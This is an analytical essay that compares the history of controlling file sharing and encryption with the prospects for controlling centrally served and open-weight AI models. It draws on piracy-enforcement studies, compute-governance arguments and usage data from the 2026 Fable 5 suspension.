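The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the Ninth Circuit's decision on 27 June 2005. Its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, focused on how the firms had intended people to use their programs. Users had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software and were sharing billions of files a month. StreamCast had planned to attract Napster's users if a court shut Napster down, and had proposed an advertisement calling its software the "#1 alternative to Napster". Neither firm had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both could charge more for advertising as more people used their programs. The Court held that anyone who distributes a tool to promote copyright infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the tool also has lawful uses.

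Grokster closed that November. StreamCast continued to fight the case, and the trial court found that it had induced infringement, according to the law course page *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*. But the networks kept running after both firms were gone. LimeWire, another Gnutella program, became the most popular in the United States and continued until October 2010, when a court ordered its maker to stop. The company remotely disabled recent versions, but older ones still worked.

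File sharing did become less common. The research firm NPD found that 9% of American internet users downloaded music from file-sharing networks in late 2010, down from 16% three years earlier. Licensed services were growing over the same period, so the courts were not solely responsible for the decline.

The Grokster decision was a serious threat to firms that tried to attract infringers, but it gave copyright owners much weaker grounds for suing a programmer who published a general-purpose tool without trying to attract them.

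### BitTorrent and the sites that list its files

BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, was a tool of that kind. It splits a file into small pieces. Someone who downloads a film gets pieces from many other users at once and passes on the pieces they already have. Their program starts from a small torrent file, which identifies the pieces and gives the address of a tracker, a server that lists who is sharing them. Later versions can find other users without a tracker, so a short link is enough to start a download.

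BitTorrent has no search function, so people rely on websites that list torrents. The best known is The Pirate Bay. Swedish police seized its servers in May 2006, but the site was back online within three days. A Swedish court convicted four of the people behind it in 2009, and the site stayed online.

The Pirate Bay is therefore an exception to the rule that orders work against whoever has to keep a service running. Like Napster, it needed servers and people to maintain them, but it was very easy to replace. In February 2012 a user put the links to about 1.6 million of its torrents into a 90-megabyte file, small enough to send to a friend. Anyone with that file and a web server could open a substitute.

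Megaupload was far harder to replace. It was a cyberlocker, a site where people store files and share the links, and it held the films and music itself. It reportedly had 25 petabytes of users' files, almost 300 million times the size of that list of links, and accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic (Danaher and Smith, 2014, *Gone in 60 Seconds*). The US Department of Justice seized its servers on 19 January 2012. Within three days none of the files was available, and links to them on other websites no longer worked.

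### What the closures and blocks achieved

Danaher and Smith used Megaupload's uneven popularity to measure the effect of closing it. In December 2011, about 17% of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with under 2% in the United States. If the closure pushed people towards legal films, sales should have risen most where the site had been most popular. Three Hollywood studios supplied their weekly digital sales and rentals in 12 countries, and the study compared each country's figures before and after the closure, allowing for national trends and the Christmas peak. Its model for sales amounts to this:

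sales after the closure ÷ sales without it = *e*^(*βm*)

Here *m* is the share of a country's internet users who had visited the site. Estimates of *β* ranged from about 2.5 to 3.3. With the lower value, the closure raised sales by about 5% in the United States and 53% in Spain. The studios' digital revenue over the next 18 weeks was 6.5% to 8.5% higher than it would have been without the closure, on a sales-weighted average across the 12 countries. The same test found no such pattern the following winter, when there was no closure.

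The direction of the result looks sound, but its size is less certain. Much of the correlation for sales came from four countries where Megaupload had been popular: France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico. Spain's 53% applies to a market that had bought only about 2,400 of the studios' films a week. The United States accounted for more than three fifths of all sales but had the lowest share of Megaupload visitors, so the American estimate depends heavily on what happened elsewhere. The study also can't be used to determine whether people returned to piracy after the 18 weeks.

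Most of Megaupload's users did not become customers of these studios. Closing the site led to 53,500 to 66,400 extra sales and rentals a week, worth $400,000 to $500,000 at the study's average prices. About 24 million people in the 12 countries had visited the two sites in December, so there was roughly one extra transaction a week for every 400 visitors. Some of the other visitors may have bought DVDs or other studios' films, which the data don't cover.

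Blocking a website is a weaker measure than closing it, because the site and its files stay online. British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, with 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more video piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied all three rounds in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, using data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. The blocks applied to everyone but should have affected the heaviest users of the blocked sites most, so the study compared how heavy and light users' behaviour changed.

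Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal services. Its heaviest users averaged 231 visits a month before the block and 12 afterwards. Their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 a month to 103. They also made more visits to sites selling virtual private networks (VPNs), which get round a national block by disguising the user's location. Their visits to paid streaming sites fell slightly, from 2.7 a month to 2.0.

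Those extra torrent visits replaced only about a tenth of the visits lost, but piracy itself may not have fallen as sharply. One visit can lead to any number of downloads, and some people may have reached The Pirate Bay through substitute addresses that the data missed.

The larger rounds worked better. In 2014, visits to the blocked sites fell by 88%, visits to other piracy sites also fell, and the blocks increased affected users' visits to paid streaming services by 7% to 12%. The 2013 round had similar results. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding a replacement. When one site is blocked, most of its users already know another, but when dozens are blocked at once, a Netflix subscription may seem less trouble than searching for a new site, learning how it works and risking malicious software.

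Their review of other research finds the same contrast between removing files and removing one route to them. The table combines that review with the two studies above.

| Action | What the authorities or copyright owners removed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of Megaupload, 2012 | The files | Studios' digital film revenue up 6.5% to 8.5% |
| Takedown notices for pirated books | The files and search results | Sales of the protected titles up 15% |
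| Closure of Kino.to, a German site of links | One set of links | No rise in legal use; new link sites appeared |
| Dutch block of The Pirate Bay | One route | No lasting fall in piracy |
| British block of The Pirate Bay, 2012 | One route | No rise in legal use |
| British blocks of 19 and 53 sites, 2013 and 2014 | Many routes | Legal streaming visits up 7% to 12% |
| French law that threatened repeat offenders with penalties | Nothing | Digital music sales up about 25% |
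| Swedish law that made it easier to sue file sharers | Nothing | Music sales up 36% for six months, then back to normal |

The French and Swedish laws targeted users instead of services. Their effects were among the largest in the table, but Sweden's disappeared when enforcement weakened. Such measures are also expensive and unpopular, which is one reason governments began targeting the sites instead.

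The film industry had a stake in these findings. Danaher, Smith and Telang's *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2018), an earlier version of the British study, discloses that their research programme received gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America but gave it no editorial control. The association would hardly have wanted the finding that the block on The Pirate Bay failed, which makes the other findings easier to trust.

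### Listeners return to central services

Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after Napster appeared. The recovery came from services that were easier to use than piracy. Apple opened its iTunes Store in 2003 and sold songs for 99 cents each. Spotify launched in Europe in 2008 and offered a large licensed catalogue, free with advertisements or for a monthly fee. By 2024, streaming brought in 69% of recorded music revenue and had 752 million paying subscribers, according to the international record industry body IFPI.

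There is some direct evidence that streaming replaced piracy. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel estimated in 2015 that every 47 extra Spotify streams displaced about one unpaid download. Piracy has survived better where viewers need several subscriptions to see everything they want. MUSO, which tracks piracy and sells anti-piracy services, counted about 216 billion visits to piracy sites in 2024, well under a tenth of them for music.

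Spotify was partly a peer-to-peer network until it phased that system out in 2014. Its engineers reported in 2010 that about 9% of the music people played came from the company's servers, about 36% from other users' computers, and the rest from copies already stored on the listener's own machine. Spotify could still remove a song or close an account, because its program played only what the company's servers authorised.

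A court that wants a recording removed from Spotify today can order one company to remove it, as the court in the Napster case could. The old copies still exist, and anyone can still install a BitTorrent program, but most people have little reason to.

### PGP and the investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Encryption software gave the authorities even fewer targets. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email and files. A recent Senate bill had included a call for makers of communications equipment to keep messages readable for the government, and Zimmermann wanted people to have strong encryption before any such law passed.

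Each PGP user has a public key, which they can give to anyone, and a private key, which they keep secret. The sender's program encrypts the message with a random key, encrypts that key with the recipient's public key, and sends both. Only the recipient's private key can decrypt the random key, which then decrypts the message. The two users' own computers do all of this, and the encrypted message travels as ordinary email. PGP therefore had no index, accounts or server that a court could shut down.

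Friends of Zimmermann posted the program on bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and people abroad soon had it. At the time, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. The US Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. Federal prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason.

A conviction would have punished Zimmermann and might have scared other programmers, but it couldn't have withdrawn PGP from circulation. The rules did not cover printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code (the text that programmers write) as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe legally scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the program from them.

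But PGP was hard to use. For *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), the computer scientists Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with it. Only four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. The government had failed to keep strong encryption from determined people, but most people's messages stayed readable.

### Export rules and weakened products

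The same export rules were much more effective against companies, which had foreign sales to lose. From 1992, under an agreement with the software industry, the US government quickly approved mass-market products for export if their encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped agency to try them all. Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, therefore made a 128-bit edition for Americans and a 40-bit edition for everyone else. Many Americans also ended up with the 40-bit edition because it was easier to get.

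In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke the encryption on a message from the export edition. About 120 workstations and two larger computers took eight days to find the key. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would have taken about 3 × 10^26 times as long.

In 1996, Lotus, which made the Notes email program, found another way to satisfy the rules. Its international edition used 64-bit keys, but encrypted 24 bits of each key so that the US National Security Agency could read them. The agency then had to guess only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to guess all 64.

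Weak encryption made to comply with export rules stayed in use after the rules ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys from that era, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them. Breaking such a key took about $100 of rented computing.

U.S. export rules never kept strong encryption inside the United States. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. A foreign bank that wanted strong encryption could buy it from a company outside the United States. But for most of a decade, the rules did delay strong encryption from becoming the default in the American products that ordinary people abroad used.

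### The Bernstein case and the relaxation of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring permission to publish it violated the First Amendment.

The trial judge agreed, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the decision two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It found that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline for a decision and no court review. The opinion covered source code but not necessarily the finished program that a computer runs.

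This ruling never became a binding precedent, though people often credit it with ending the controls. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel. Two weeks earlier, the White House had announced that it would relax the rules, under pressure from software companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors. The prospect of losing in court may have helped persuade it. The rehearing never took place, and the trial court dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

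The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review, except to a few embargoed countries. Anyone could put freely available encryption source code on the internet if they told the government where it was. Some controls and reporting duties remained, but the government had largely stopped trying to keep strong encryption out of mass-market software.

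### Encryption as a service

Most people got strong encryption through hosted services rather than programs like PGP. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion users, who didn't have to do anything. Only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so WhatsApp's servers can't read the messages. But the servers still have to deliver them, and most people get the app from Apple's or Google's app store. In April 2024 Apple removed WhatsApp and Signal, another encrypted messenger, from its Chinese app store on the government's orders.

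Stored files depend on a company in the same way. Apple keeps the keys to most iPhone backups and photographs in iCloud, so it can recover the files for a customer who forgets a password or hand them over under a warrant. Since December 2022 it has also offered an option called Advanced Data Protection. This option creates and stores the keys on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the files even if a court orders it to (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

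The British government ordered Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts. The order was a technical capability notice, which is secret and requires a company to maintain the means to help investigators. In February 2025 Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain instead of building a way around it.

New users lost the option immediately, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). Apple couldn't switch it off for people who had already turned it on, because their devices held the only keys. Apple said these users would have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts. Apple didn't control the keys, but it controlled the service that stored the files, so it could still force users to choose between keeping the option on and keeping their accounts.

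In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order, limited to British users' data. Officials would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed.

That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple a notice. Apple, the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty, and two individuals had brought the cases. The tribunal found that the government had not shown how admitting it had given the notice would damage national security.

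The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and the text of the notice remains secret. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the parties are aiming for a hearing on those questions in the first half of 2027. Two days after the judgment, users outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection.

The British government has therefore obtained much of what it wanted in Britain. For British customers without the option, Apple again holds the keys to backups and photographs and can hand over the contents under a warrant. People in Britain who want to keep Apple from reading their files can still encrypt them with a descendant of PGP before uploading them, or store them on a disk at home. An order to Apple doesn't prevent either, but few people are likely to take the trouble.

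## Does central serving make AI easier to control than those technologies?

Central serving does make closed models easier to control. Napster's users kept their music when its servers stopped, and PGP never needed a server, but someone who loses access to a closed model has no copy to run. The answer is less clear for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies, but the largest models need machines that few people own. A small open-weight model on a laptop is about as hard for a government to control as PGP was.

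### Feature by feature

| Feature | Copied music | PGP | Large open-weight model (Kimi K3) | Small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the copy | A few megabytes per song | Small enough to print as a book | 1.56 terabytes | Under 5 gigabytes for eight billion weights |
| Cost of running it | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | About $472,000 a year for a rented server | Electricity, on a computer the user already owns |
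| Need for updates | None for the song, though sharing programs must match the network | Occasional security fixes | None to keep working, but newer models soon overtake it | The same |
| Quality lost by leaving the service | Little or none | None in strength, but it is harder to use | Three to seven months of progress | Ten months of progress or more |
| Operators to target | One for Napster, many replaceable sites for BitTorrent | None | Dozens of hosts, and the cloud companies | None after the download |
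| Main motive to leave | Free music | Privacy | Price, privacy, fear of losing access | Privacy, use without a connection |

Running Kimi K3 is expensive, but the size of its file is not much of an obstacle to getting a copy. It fits on an ordinary two-terabyte disk, and a connection of 100 megabits per second can download it in about a day and a half.

Like Napster, a closed model has one company that can switch it off, and its users depend on that company even more than Napster's users did. Napster spent months in 2001 trying to filter recordings before the courts kept it offline. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 within hours of the directive. Willison (2026), who had a script sending the model repeated requests, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

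Publishing a model's weights is more like putting a file on BitTorrent, because anyone with a copy can pass it on. The hosts that serve such models fall between The Pirate Bay, which was easy to replace, and Megaupload, which wasn't. A new host can start serving Kimi K3 with one expensive server, but it needs many more to take on a busy competitor's customers.

AI differs from both technologies in two ways. Everyone who downloads a film through BitTorrent also supplies pieces of it to others, so popular files become easier to get, but someone who runs a model privately doesn't give anyone else more computing capacity. Volunteers could pool their machines, as Gretzinger proposes, but the chips that run a large model have to exchange results for every token, and home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a server.

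Models also become outdated. A model copied in 2024 is now far behind the frontier, unlike a song copied in 2001, which sounds the same today. A company that controls access to its newest model therefore has something new to withhold with each release.

Individuals also have less reason to leave central services for AI than they had for music. Napster gave away music that shops sold, but the main AI assistants already have free versions. Only about one ChatGPT user in twelve pays, so most people would save nothing by running a model themselves. Governments outside the United States and China have a stronger motive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that the June directive showed that the producing country can withdraw access to frontier models in days, regardless of alliances. It recommends open-weight models as one of several hedges, along with control over where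 inference takes place and negotiated guarantees of access.

### Control through computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the fullest argument that governments can control AI better than older software. Chips are physical objects, so a government can detect them, count them and keep them from particular buyers, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. Sastry and colleagues accept that trained models have none of these properties and are easy to share, but they argue that large-scale inference, like large-scale training, needs centralised systems in data centres. Heim and colleagues would use the cloud companies that own those data centres as intermediaries to keep records, verify customers and enforce rules.

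Harmful uses of AI can take little computing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 in computing. No public model completed the attack, but an attempt that cheap would hardly stand out in a cloud company's records. Sastry and colleagues largely concede this point. They would exclude small-scale computing from regulation, partly to protect privacy, and say that governments will need other methods for small systems that pose large risks. Their argument therefore applies to services with millions of users and to the training of new frontier models, but hardly to a single group using one server.

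Even for large services, few rules on inference exist. *Beyond Training* (2026) states, "Compute governance, as currently practised, is a governance of training." The paper rates the readiness of various methods for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference. It says that engineers develop these methods without a legal framework for using them, while policy writers propose duties without asking which methods could enforce them. In June, the US government had no more targeted option than an order that ended up closing Fable 5 to everybody.

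Control would become easier in one respect if good answers came to depend more on the computing spent on each question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, works through that possibility with a rule of thumb:

effective scale-up = training scale-up + 0.7 × inference scale-up

Each term counts factors of ten, so using 100 times as much computing on an answer (two factors of ten) is worth 1.4 factors of ten in training, or about 25 times as much training computing. Anyone who copies or steals the weights of such a model saves the cost of training it but still has to pay for the computing behind every answer. If each answer takes enough computing, a copy is of little use to someone without a data centre.

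Ord also explains why the same change could weaken control. Developers train a model most efficiently in one place, but they can spread inference across many sites, which makes it harder for a government to track. A user with only a few important questions can also use an enormous amount of computing on each. By the rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual computing per task would perform about as well as one trained with 10^27, but its training would still fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for stricter regulation. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping beyond some amount of computing, but adds that developers were raising that limit quickly.

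Ord also considers a different path, in which developers use slow, expensive reasoning to produce training data for the next model. The ability is then in that model's weights, so a copy of them is valuable again. The progress of small models suggests a good deal of this has happened. A gaming graphics card can now run a model about as capable as o3, one of the reasoning models Ord discusses.

### Preparing for the spread

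Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should rely on controlling access at all. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, the main approach to catastrophic risks. In a 2026 sequel from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call limits on the spread of AI brittle, because one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat the limits and leave society unprepared. They argue that governments would have to restrict open-weight models, and eventually even API access to capable models, to keep such limits working.

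One of their precedents is encryption, which became the basis of online banking and shopping after the US government dropped most of its restrictions on it. Another is software that searches programs for flaws. It has outperformed unaided people for years and is free to download, but it has helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have more access to their own systems.

The sequel answers the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is different because dangerous abilities can emerge in many fields without even the developers expecting them. Unnoticed dangers are hard to prepare for, but Kapoor and Narayanan reply that many defences work wherever the danger comes from. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, makes an attack harder whether or not the attacker had help from AI.

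Their reply is good for dangers that resemble known ones but weaker for really new ones. They admit that governments have a poor record of paying for resilience. The encryption precedent is less one-sided than they suggest, because the export rules partly worked. That success, though, left many people with weak protection, which supports their warning about the harm that restrictions can do.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, draws a distinction that explains much of this disagreement. Some policies target the frontier, wherever it is, while others target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Frontier systems always need scarce resources, so governments can hope to keep track of them, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs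 less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch everyone who owns land.

Toner therefore treats the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, put new AI tools into widely used defensive software, and stockpile protective equipment for epidemics. Toner would also lengthen the buffer by delaying public releases and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to adaptation as a complement to changing what models can do.

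Toner herself raises the hardest objection, that the buffer may be too short. Someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure companies could prove very slow to change. The measured lags make this worry more serious. Toner wrote that an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster often reaches a gaming chip in only a couple of years, but for o3 it took about ten months from release, and in cybersecurity, open-weight models have recently caught up in four to seven months. Toner replies that using whatever time there is would still be better than trying to deny access forever.

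On this view, the main benefit of central serving is the buffer it provides, which a developer gives up by publishing a frontier model's weights on the day it is released.

These writers agree more than the titles of their work suggest. Sastry and colleagues don't propose to police small machines, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short restrictions can help defenders, and Toner supports export controls on chips when they target the frontier. They disagree mainly about how governments should divide their effort between delay and preparation.

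### Did the suspension drive people to open-weight models?

A restriction could defeat its own purpose by pushing people to models that are harder to control. Napster's closure is the usual example. Grokster's and StreamCast's programs were downloaded many times, but the downloads don't show how many people had come from Napster. Researchers could look for the same effect in AI by studying the suspension of Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026.

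Many observers expected it. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) on 16 June called the ban "a great move for China". Two days later, The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) described open-weight coding models as a backup that businesses could use immediately.

The most direct evidence comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), which tracked 297 developers who had been using Fable 5 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anthropic's coding tool can label a proposed change with the name of the model that helped write it. Before the suspension, 82% of these developers' labelled changes listed Fable 5. During the suspension, 75% listed Opus 4.8, the next best Claude model. After Fable 5 returned, only 27% listed it.

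The labels cover only Claude, so a developer who moved to an open-weight model would stop producing them. If many of these developers had stopped using Claude during the suspension, the share of their proposed changes with a Claude label should have fallen below its level before Fable 5's release. It was 6.7%, the same as before the release. This evidence is limited, because more than nine tenths of their work had no label and could have involved any model or none.

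Fable 5 users had little reason to switch to a model other than Opus 4.8. Hua found that projects accepted the developers' changes within a week only 1.4 percentage points more often when Fable 5 was available, a difference well within the margin of error. The developers themselves accepted nearly all of these changes, so the measure reflects their satisfaction more than the quality of the code. The models did differ on harder work. Tom's Hardware reports that in one test of long office projects, Fable 5 scored 1,587 Elo points, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. By the usual formula, Opus would beat GLM-5.2 in about 63% of comparisons, so a Fable 5 user who chose GLM-5.2 gave up more quality than one who stayed with Claude and used Opus.

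*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each developer's weekly share of input tokens on OpenRouter and concluded that GLM had taken most of the share that Anthropic lost. The combined share of the Chinese developers in its figures does not show the same displacement.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | GLM | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | All five Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
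| 2 to 8 (before Fable 5) | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 9 to 15 (release, then suspension) | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 16 to 22 (GLM-5.2 released) | 17.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 23 to 29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 59.1% | 65.8% |

The five developers' models are mostly open-weight, and their combined share hardly changed. GLM grew while the other four shrank. Anthropic's share fell 3.1 points from a peak that Fable 5 had created, but only 1.5 points from the week before the release. Total traffic was also growing. Anthropic's models processed about 4.6 trillion input tokens in the first week and 5.6 trillion in the last, so Anthropic had more traffic after losing Fable 5 than before releasing it.

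The figures are incomplete. GLM's share in early June was nearly 2%, not zero, because the older GLM-5.1 was handling about 63 billion tokens a day. The developers that *Quantitative Analysis* lists, including OpenAI and Google, which the table omits, account for only about 95% of the last week's traffic. Some of the rest may have gone to other open-weight models.

The surge in GLM traffic began with the release of GLM-5.2 rather than the suspension of Fable 5. Fable 5 went offline on a Friday evening, and GLM-5.2 came out the following Tuesday. On the Monday in between, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM-5.1 handled 50 billion tokens, fewer than usual. GLM traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens on Tuesday and 600 billion on Wednesday. Tunguz finds that open-weight use on OpenRouter generally jumps when new models come out. However, one working day is a very short test, and the loss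 of Fable 5 may still have made some developers more willing to try GLM-5.2.

Vercel's gateway data show no jump in the open-weight share during the suspension either. The share had been rising since April, but Constellation Research's figure for 24 June, twelve days into the suspension, is about the same as the June average. By late August, well after Fable 5 had returned, the share had more than doubled. Moonshot released Kimi K3 two weeks after the suspension ended, so the suspension does not explain that model's growth.

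Price is the obvious reason for developers to switch to Chinese models. GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026). Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that use of Chinese models on OpenRouter grew sevenfold from March to August as developers moved easier tasks to cheaper models. That growth started three months before the suspension.

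Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 came back, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Fable 5 had been available for only four days in June, and a full month will bring in many more teams than four days can, so the high share of new teams doesn't show that the first users had left for good.

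The suspension therefore probably didn't push many users to open-weight models, though the data can't rule out a small shift. It was also a mild test, because it removed only Anthropic's two newest models, for less than three weeks, and users still had older versions of Claude as well as GPT and Gemini. A lasting ban on all American closed models would leave them with far fewer alternatives. Some businesses may also have added an open-weight model later, in case of another order, which June's traffic would not show.

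### Mass use and determined users

Most users follow price and convenience, which limits how much control a government loses when they switch models. Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they learn to run them, and the traffic reported by hosting companies fits that expectation. Together AI claims more than 400 trillion tokens a month, and Fireworks, another host, claims more than 40 trillion a day. A business that loses access to a closed model will therefore probably move to another company's servers. Its government can regulate that company too, unless both the company and its servers are abroad. By contrast, people who left Napster for Gnutella joined a network that no company could switch off.

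The British website blocks increased legal viewing only when they covered many sites at once, which suggests how ordinary users might react to broader restrictions. Restricting one model mostly sends people to the next most convenient one, so a government that wanted to change what most people use would have to restrict many services together.

A determined group needs only one working copy of a model and, if the model is large, one server. Eight B300s, which can run Kimi K3, cost about $9,000 a week to rent at Spheron's November price. For such a group, the main constraint is the model's ability to do the job.

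Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test by Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, in which Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network that took 32 steps to cross. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the testers did.

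An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts on the same target are not independent, and the National Cyber Security Centre found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Still, a model with a low success rate can be good enough for an attacker who has many targets and doesn't care which attacks succeed.

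Even capable attackers sometimes use hosted services. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group could have run an open-weight model privately, but it chose a hosted one, where Anthropic could detect the activity. As open-weight models improve, attackers will have less reason to risk detection on a hosted service.

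### Will developers keep publishing weights?

Anyone who bought a CD could put a new album on the file-sharing networks, but for a new frontier-level open-weight model to appear, a company has to pay for the training and then give the model away. Only a few companies do this, and most of them are Chinese. A government with authority over those companies can restrict the release of future models in a way that no government could restrict the sharing of new albums.

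On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access from abroad through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

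The exemption covers models that are already public, which China couldn't recall anyway. If the first release of a listed technology counts as an export, Beijing could block a new model before its developer publishes it, which is the only time blocking would work. The promise of simplified licences, and the commerce ministry's statement that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, suggest that Beijing doesn't intend to refuse often. The draft is also almost the reverse of the American directive against Fable 5, which restricted foreigners' use of a hosted service. Under the Chinese rules, foreigners could still use a restricted model through its developer's own service, and the developer could still cut them off.

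Commercial pressure may matter more than licensing. Open-weight models earned very little on Vercel's gateway until July, when customers began to use Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 for expensive work. A developer that can charge a good price for its model loses more when other hosts can serve the same weights. Moonshot already kept Kimi K3 to itself for eleven days, and Alibaba offers some of its best models only as a service.

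Publishing weights still brings Chinese developers customers they couldn't otherwise get. Airbnb uses Chinese models only through service providers in the United States, which would be impossible if the developers kept the weights private. Moonshot ran out of computing capacity within days of unveiling Kimi K3, so other hosts could serve people it had to turn away. Outside developers have also made the Qwen models more useful to Alibaba's customers by building more than 151,000 variants, according to a Hugging Face count cited by Constellation Research. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, American companies could fill part of the gap, since Amazon publishes Ergo's weights and Meta plans to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2.

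If the leading developers stopped releasing downloadable models, new abilities would again be available only through services, and the gap between those services and what people can run themselves would keep widening. But models that people had already downloaded would keep working. GLM-5.3 can already turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, and no later licensing rule can take that ability away from people who have downloaded the model.
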